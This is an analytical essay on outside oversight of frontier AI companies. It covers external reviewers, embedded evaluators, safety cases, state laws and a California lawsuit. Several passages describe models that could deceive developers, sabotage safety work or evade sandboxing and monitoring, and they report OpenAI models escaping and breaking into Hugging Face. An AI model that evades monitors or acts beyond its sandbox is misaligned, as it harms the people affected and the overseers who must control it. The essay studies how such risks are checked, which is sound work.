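If Anthropic or OpenAI had had an internal observer who didn't answer to its executives, the public might know how often staff saw a serious warning and continued anyway. A compromise between rules and discretion builds on this idea by leaving decisions to the company but letting a body it doesn't control see the evidence and report on them. At the company with the late filters, the head of safety could still argue for launching next week, but an outsider would read the test results and say publicly whether her argument was sound.

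How much this protects anyone depends on what the outsider is there to do.

| Job | Question about the late filters | A real instance |
|---|---|---|
| Checking procedure | Did the company run the tests and get the approvals that its policy requires? | Anthropic's annual compliance review |
| Checking a risk claim | Do the half-finished filters really stop nearly every attempt? | METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
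| Blocking a decision | May the company launch next week? | Approval by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation |

An outsider who checks only procedure could approve a dangerous launch. Anthropic has promised to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the main procedural steps in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the review does not cover "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the chief executive approved a Risk Report without assessing whether the report was right.

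### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of the policy requires external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if someone who read only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agreed with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are significant, so the executives can't avoid a review just by calling the redactions minor.

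The second condition makes some sense, since anyone can criticize a public report. But even a complete report only describes the evidence, and readers can't inspect the test logs. The first condition excludes many cases. The company with the late filters would not need a review under these rules, even if it blacked out its whole chapter on weapons. Its model gives dangerous advice but doesn't automate research, so a review would happen only if the trust asked for it.

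Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organization and the people who do the work may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have a relative, partner or housemate there. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies. The policy doesn't specify who pays the reviewers, but it seems to allow Anthropic to pay them a fee as long as they have enough other income.

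Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, although Anthropic may divide the chapters among several reviewers. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep confidential details, such as a model's size and cost, to themselves, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also judge whether the redactions were reasonable and whether the redacted material affects any disagreement. The legislator still can't see the redacted evidence and has to trust the reviewer's account of it. That is easier than trusting the company's account because the reviewer isn't selling a model.

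Reviewers can say they disagree with the report, but Anthropic can go ahead anyway. Their review may also come too late. Executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of that. Risk Reports mostly cover models already on sale, so a reviewer might conclude two months after the launch that the filters were too weak. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the external review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but it hasn't promised this.

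Anthropic allowed an outside review before one was compulsory. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that dealt with models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. The evaluators tried to mark each place where their conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see.

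METR (2026) published this review in May in two versions, an original and an update, because it expected Anthropic to revise its report. METR promised to update the review again if Anthropic made other changes that materially affected METR's opinions. This suggests that a reviewer with no formal power can get a company to correct its public statements, though the correction came more than two months after Anthropic's report. It doesn't show that a reviewer can change what the company does.

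### Arguments a reviewer can take apart

A safety case is more useful to a reviewer than a general assurance because it divides the conclusion into claims and gives evidence for each. For the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, for example, Anthropic expects the developer to argue from some combination of strict limits on what the model can access, tests showing that it couldn't do serious damage unnoticed, monitoring of its behaviour, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. A reviewer can accept three of these and reject the fourth, so the company knows which evidence it has to improve.

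The reviewer also needs to ask whether the claims could fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests for deception miss one hostile model in ten, and that monitoring also misses one in ten. If the errors are unrelated, one hostile model in a hundred gets past both. If the same models fool both the tests and the monitors, one in ten gets past both, and a company that multiplied the two figures would understate the danger by a factor of ten. Anthropic's policy considers an extreme version of this problem, in which AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment and could have tampered with the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence in that situation.

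METR, an outside organization, has already reviewed the arguments in Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, in October 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI also uses safety cases now, but its own leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

A safety case alone gives outsiders no rights, since the company chooses who reads it and what happens if the reader isn't convinced. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ideally decide, for all frontier developers, which arguments are adequate.

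### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A misaligned model could do serious harm while only the company's staff were using it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on how the company works, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so final testing could not have caught it. Apollo is moving towards embedded work, so it would gain if companies accepted its argument. But Anthropic's decision to discard three days of training supports that argument, because testing only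 the finished model would not have revealed the reason for the decision.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, which Amodei wrote they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). They would also report incidents and help assess the company's training as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman called it a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

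Anthropic acted within five weeks, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access. The team has six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that details of the architecture might leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it.

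METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought a large say over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. But a trade secret may also be evidence about risk. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication. It also promised that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

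Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish their answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review, but for now SecureBio needs approval to publish any disagreement with the chapter. These terms also seem to fall short of the policy's rules for external review, which let reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

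Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. They can't easily share the work, because METR's other staff, even those working with Anthropic on different projects, have no access to it. Krell also thinks Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners counts against the company, since a large bank has whole teams of examiners. A more important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish.

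A small team can still find problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But the parts that a team of six hasn't examined yet may have vulnerabilities too.

The team should also be able to answer some questions that outsiders couldn't during the summer, such as whether Anthropic had paused any of its training. How quickly METR publishes will determine whether the public hears the answers in time.

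It is unclear whether OpenAI has embedded anyone since Altman's pledge. It had already taken part, along with Anthropic, Google and Meta, in a temporary exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning those models write before answering. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Such a statement is very useful to readers who can't see the redactions, and a company with nothing important to hide gives up little by allowing it.

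### Should companies have to accept review now?

Karnofsky's reasons for not yet making external review compulsory were the high stakes, people's limited experience with such reviews, and the shortage of impartial reviewers. Each reason has some merit. A company that hands over an unredacted report may have its secrets leaked, and a mistaken verdict could damage the company or falsely reassure everyone else. If review were compulsory and no good reviewer were available, the company would have to hire a bad one or break its promise. Karnofsky saw the same problem with safeguards that Anthropic had promised before it knew how to build them.

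Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help ease the shortage. A commitment to work with outside organizations would be "a credible demand signal" even if no established ones exist to do this work. An evaluator thinking of hiring two biologists needs to know that there will be reports for them to read next year. Anthropic calls external review an experiment, which it could end at any time. If it made a firm promise, the evaluator could hire the biologists, and a charity or a government might be more willing to fund them.

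But the promise could also lead to a new organization that existed only to review Anthropic's reports. Such a reviewer would depend on Anthropic, which the company's own rules advise against. Money from other sources would help, and so would a similar promise from OpenAI or Google, provided the reviewer could survive losing any one of them.

Events since February partly support both sides. Anthropic and METR gained experience from voluntary reviews before they tried anything more ambitious, which is roughly the order Karnofsky wanted. But once Anthropic publicly committed to embedded evaluators, it had a team in place in about a month, so the company's willingness to grant access may have mattered as much as the supply of reviewers. By November, Amodei (2026) was listing embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would now find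 it hard to argue that everyone needs more practice before it can promise an ordinary review of a Risk Report.

Impartial reviewers are still scarce. METR carried out most of the reviews described here, and it helped invent the policies it now reviews. It has no stake in Anthropic's sales, but it may well want these policies to succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose whom to invite, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has proposed that a future law include a rating and assignment system that would stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic could do something similar without a law by letting the trust pick the reviewers instead of just approving them.

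A firm commitment could start small. Anthropic could promise that at least one outsider will review one chapter of every Risk Report, and that the reviewer will choose the chapter, even if it is the one the company least wants anyone to read. Anthropic already does nearly this much voluntarily, and the promise would not delay any launch.

### Who could stop a launch?

The reviewers described so far can embarrass a company but can't stop it. Two bodies within the companies' own governance have more formal authority.

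Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receives regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. Any external review it asks for may be private, so the public might never see it. The board and the trust must approve a report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, but this rule leaves a gap. The head of safety would need their approval if she argued that anyone refused by her filters would use a rival's model, but only the executives' approval if she argued that her half-finished filters were good enough. That gives her a reason to prefer the second argument, even if she finds the first more convincing. The policy also requires approval for the Risk Report rather than the launch, so it is unclear whether the company would have to wait for approval before launching.

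At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions about safeguards, and the full board can reverse those decisions. But these are the company's own directors, and outsiders might not find out if they disagreed with the executives in private.

Directors and trustees also rely heavily on what the company's staff tell them. METR's team can check for itself but has no vote. If METR reported to the trust as well as the public, and the trust could delay any launch, this arrangement would come much closer to what the biosecurity researcher wants. But a body with a veto has to be right most of the time, as the earlier example of a fallible reviewer showed, and nobody has measured how often METR or the trust is right. Companies would also have much more reason to choose lenient evaluators if an evaluator's findings could delay a launch.

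A smaller step would be to require the board to answer any METR objection to a launch in writing and publish the answer, with any secrets removed, before the model went on sale. The company could still go ahead, and a mistaken objection would delay the launch by a few days instead of eight weeks. But the directors would have to give a reason under their own names before anyone knew how the launch would turn out. This would work only if evaluators saw the evidence before the launch, which employee-like access makes possible and a review of a Risk Report usually doesn't.

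To avoid relying on anyone's willingness to say no, some researchers have proposed building limits into the chips that train AI models. For example, chips might be unable to take part in a very large training run without a code from an outside body. Executives who changed their minds about a pause could not restart the run by themselves. This is still a proposal, and it suits only some promises. A chip can count calculations, but it can't test whether a filter would stop a determined novice. Limits on training also wouldn't help with the company whose filters are late, because it has already finished training its model.

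## What changes when the law or an agreement binds all developers?

The head of safety's strongest reason for launching with half-finished filters is that her rival will launch anyway. A law could remove that reason by requiring every developer to have the same filters before selling a model that can give weapons advice. Both companies would then have to wait, so neither would lose customers to the other by being careful.

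Most of the rules that governments have adopted so far instead require each company to write a safety policy and follow it, so two companies with similar models may have to keep very different promises. The requirement to follow the policy may also weaken what it promises. If the state can fine a company for breaching its own policy, the company has a reason to promise less, or to word its promises so loosely that nobody can prove a breach.

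### Rules in California, New York and Europe

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice, and argue that China should require safety policies too.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must write | A public framework for managing catastrophic risk | A public framework that describes its tests "in detail" | A framework, finished before the model goes on the market |
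| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade their developer's control | Misuse and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| What the company decides | Its thresholds and safeguards | Its tests and safeguards | Its risk tiers, which must be measurable and include one that no current model has reached |
| Shortest deadline for reporting an incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | Two days |

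The European code comes closest to a common standard. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, so a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and those frameworks must meet the code's criteria. Each signatory still defines its own tiers, but it must estimate when it might build a model beyond its highest one, so that the authorities can prepare.

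California's SB 53 lets companies decide more for themselves. Suppose the company whose filters are late has promised in its framework to block 99 per cent of requests for weapons advice, while its rival has promised "appropriate" safeguards. If both launch next week with weak filters, the first will have broken the law, but the second probably won't have. The law binds both companies, but it increases the disadvantage of the one that promised more.

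The law does more to equalize disclosure. Rivals can no longer keep quiet about having no policy, and they must report serious incidents. Williams and Freund point out that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that companies are expected to include broadly the same information in them as Anthropic puts in its Risk Reports. A company that volunteers such information is therefore at less of a disadvantage than it would be if its competitors could stay silent.

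The fines for breaching SB 53 are small for a large company. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The fines apply to failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. If, hypothetically, launching eight weeks early earned a company $100 million, the maximum fine for one violation would be 1 per cent of that. A court might find several violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as one.

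The attorney general enforces the law, and The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that his office is "beefing up" its in-house AI expertise. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office. From January 2027, that office must publish an annual summary of incidents, and the attorney general's office must publish one of what employees have reported. But ZwillGen explains that these summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, so the legislator may learn that four serious incidents happened without learning which company had them.

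Employees may be the most useful check, because they can see decisions that never reach the public. *SB 53* bars a developer from using a contract to stop certain employees from taking their concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and from retaliating if they do. The protection covers staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. It would probably cover a biologist on the team that tested the late filters, but not a salesman who overheard that they didn't work.

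New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, including through a December 2025 executive order, but Zhang and colleagues write that it generally can't override state AI laws without an act of Congress.

None of this does much to constrain a rival in China. Chinese developers must register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release, which is stricter than anything in California. But the assessment mostly concerns content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values", rather than whether it could help someone make a weapon. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test models before release. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require companies to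 test for catastrophic risks and to have a policy for responding to the results. Such rules would weaken an American company's case for rushing because it fears a Chinese competitor.

### Do fines make companies promise less?

Suppose a company is certain it can build a filter that stops 90 per cent of attempts to get past it, and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 99 per cent. It might publish 99 per cent as its target if the only penalty for missing it were embarrassment. If the company could be fined, its lawyers will prefer a target of 90 per cent, even if its engineers work just as hard.

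The policies that SaferAI scored were already vague in 2025, before SB 53 took effect in 2026 and made fines possible in California. In August 2025, the month before California's governor signed the bill, xAI weakened its promise to notify law enforcement. Companies could have anticipated the law, but they also have older reasons to want flexibility. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, citing rivals, politics and the difficulty of measuring risk. The dates alone can't show whether the threat of a fine played any part.

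The clearer change is that some companies now keep two documents. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and, according to Williams and Freund, a separate Frontier Compliance Framework "to meet its statutory obligations". OpenAI did much the same in May 2026 by publishing its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework.

This separation makes sense for Anthropic because its voluntary policy contains recommendations that it doesn't promise to meet alone, and its Roadmap contains goals that it may miss. If the state treated all of that as the framework Anthropic must legally follow, each missed goal could lead to a dispute over a fine, and Anthropic would have a strong incentive to set easier goals. With its legal duties in a separate document, Anthropic can keep its ambitions out of the legal framework. It can also revise the voluntary policy, as it did four times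 between April and July, without rewriting the text it gives to regulators.

The disadvantage for outsiders is that the fine may no longer apply to the promises they care about most. A legislator who knows that California requires companies to follow their frameworks could easily assume that the requirement covers a company's well-known voluntary policy, when the company has designated a different document as its framework. To find the gaps, she would have to compare the two documents and ask about every safeguard that appears only in the voluntary one.

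Readers are better off without promises that a company never meant to keep. The damage comes when sincere companies stop publishing difficult goals because they might fail. A legislature could reduce that damage by punishing false statements more heavily than missed targets, since a company can avoid lying however hard its engineering problems turn out to be. The European code has a milder version of this approach: a company's report of a serious incident doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. A legislature could also set the minimum safeguards itself, so that a company couldn't reduce its obligations by writing a weak policy.

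### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over these duties began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

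The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, which are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table with one column for the risk at each threshold and another for the safeguards. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The risk column describes a model that might get past the company's sandboxing and monitoring, on the condition that this happens "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

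OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also limits the safeguards column. The company called the wording "ambiguous" in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, and said the safeguards were needed only if a model had both abilities. It promised to make this more explicit in later versions. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the requirement didn't apply.

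The text fits the watchdog's reading better. Two entries in the safeguards column have conditions, one for external deployment and one for large-scale internal deployment, so the column could also have included a condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. Elsewhere in the framework, a row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in some dangerous ability, which fits the idea that the company was worried about the combination. And ailabwatch's summary of the framework, written long before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the things a High cybersecurity rating triggers, but added "probably".

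Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model could work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, and on the judgement of its own experts and Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work. According to OpenAI's own system card, American government testers also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.

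OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable, which it called a precaution. On autonomy, it took the lack of evidence that the model had the ability as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply them.

OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, and it thought the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment. But it reviewed what a model had done only afterwards, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the kind of report its framework describes. So if the requirement applied, OpenAI's own account suggests that the company hadn't met it.

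OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and the office does not appear to have announced any finding about GPT-5.3-Codex since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Under SB 53, a company can choose almost any plan and change it when it likes, as long as it follows the plan in the meantime and doesn't lie about it. OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy to its plan a week before the launch, which would have left much less basis for the allegation.

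The dispute shows how a fine could affect the way companies write their commitments. When outsiders accuse a company of breaking a broad promise, the obvious response is to narrow the promise in the next version. Here the narrower wording would at least be clearer, and a legislator could object to it before the next launch instead of learning OpenAI's interpretation afterwards.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seemed to meet even OpenAI's condition. "Where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. He and others also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework has a halt clause. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because one definition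 of Critical requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this but promised a technical report.

Nolan's February article described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding in California, but her July article described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. Both descriptions may have been reasonable at the time, because OpenAI published its separate compliance document between the two articles. Even well-informed readers can lose track of which promises are legally binding.

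### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California did eventually sue OpenAI, on 16 November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September as part of an inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that his office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law.

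The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he described it as one of 80 known incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

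Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so 400 violations would match one maximum fine under SB 53. The other remedies could cost OpenAI far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants the judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the judge grants it, OpenAI will have a limit that its leaders can't revise, which the biosecurity researcher has wanted from the beginning.

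The suit also gives companies a reason to say less in public about safety, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. A vague policy gives a company little protection against the nuisance claim, which is about what the company did. Separating a compliance document from a voluntary policy may not help much against the deception claim, because a promise can mislead people whether or not a statute required the company to publish it.

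OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out is a version of the argument about rivals, and it has some force because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google, although they would certainly notice it. Bonta seems to agree that one state's action isn't enough, since he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who asked Congress to regulate large AI developers. He also opposes federal attempts to stop states from acting before Congress does.

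### When do joint promises need sanctions?

Developers could promise one another to take precautions without waiting for a legislature, and each could make its promise depend on the others'. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used a mathematical model to study when this would work.

In their model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. If the winner has skipped precautions, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. With the paper's main settings and a 60 per cent risk of disaster, its formulas give a developer these average payoffs per round:

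| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Skips precautions | 61 | 30.8 |

A developer gains by skipping precautions whatever its rival does. If both skip them, each gets 30.8, but each would get 51 if both took them. With these settings, the conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. At lower risks, both developers do better if both skip precautions. At higher risks, the danger to itself is enough that each developer does better by taking them.

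Han and colleagues then let the developers offer to take precautions, with the agreement binding only if both accept it. Over time, developers copy the strategy with the highest payoff. At a 60 per cent risk, the most successful strategy is to keep the agreement with a rival that has joined it, punish that rival if it breaks the agreement, and skip precautions if the rival won't join. Developers that follow this strategy each get a payoff of about 51 when they face each other, while one that refuses to join gets only 30.8 against them.

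The agreement depends on punishment, because a developer that joins and then secretly skips precautions would get a payoff of 61 instead of 51. In the model, punishment slows the cheat. If its speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, it drops behind a careful rival moving at 1 and loses the prize, so it no longer gains by cheating. Punishing a rival may also slow the developer that does it. The agreement works well when the punisher loses 0.3 in speed and the cheat loses 1, but some cheats remain when both lose 1. An outside institution could impose the penalty instead, with similar results and without slowing the careful developer.

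The paper's title refers to a risk of over-regulation. If a regulator punished everyone who skipped precautions, it would also stop developers from taking risks that were worth taking, and nobody knows in advance which risks those are. A voluntary agreement avoids this because developers who don't join are free to take risks openly. But the model counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also killed people who had no share in the prize, precautions would be worth more than in the table, and some risks that look worth taking in the model would not be.

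In the model, when one developer refuses to join an agreement, a developer that is willing to join responds by skipping precautions too. That threat gives a company a reason to join, but if the company still refuses, the public faces two careless developers instead of one. A government could pressure the holdout in other ways, such as by refusing to buy its products.

Like the outside institution in the model, SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own promise. But every promise in the model has the same content, while a company in California can write one that is nearly empty. The penalty is also a fine, so a company that launches early keeps its lead and may gain more than it pays. To work like the punishment in the model, the penalty would have to delay the product.

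### Agreements among the companies

One of Anthropic's duties to delay applies only when all of its rivals are safer. If three companies each adopted a rule like that, all three might be careful, or each might wait for the other two and none would be. Both outcomes would be consistent with everyone's promises. To get from the second outcome to the first, the companies would need a common starting date and some way of seeing what the others had done.

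Amodei's September essay called for this kind of coordination, first among companies on the pace of development and then among governments internationally. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to let in embedded evaluators. Letting in six evaluators is a small burden compared with delaying a model, so it is much easier to do before other companies do. Companies that agreed with one another to hold back products might also face problems under competition law, which is another reason to want a government to set the terms.

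On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as voluntary standards that hold the companies to "robust internal controls". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* reports that the accord also covers outside auditors and is legally unenforceable. Trump signed it while opposing the industry's calls for a slowdown.

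The accord brings several rivals into one agreement, which no company could have done by improving its own policy. But it lacks what made the agreements in the model work. A promise of robust internal controls doesn't specify what a company must do when its filters are late, so rivals could hardly tell whether the company had cheated, and nobody would have the power to slow it down if it had. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did France's Mistral.

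Outside auditors could help with the first problem if they published their findings and held every signatory to the same standard. Solving the second would still require a law, or a contract with a penalty large enough to deter violations. For example, each company could deposit a share of its revenue with a third party and forfeit it if an auditor found that the company had launched without an agreed safeguard. A company that expected to keep its promise would lose little apart from the use of the money, though it would risk forfeiting the deposit if the auditor made a mistake.

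California's lawsuit suggests another way a voluntary accord might become partly enforceable. If a company tells the public that it has robust internal controls and a state can prove the company knew it didn't, the state could argue that the statement was deceptive, as Bonta does about OpenAI's earlier promises. Such a lawsuit would punish only the company that lied, and only after the harm was done. It would also give the signatories' lawyers a reason to keep the next accord just as vague.
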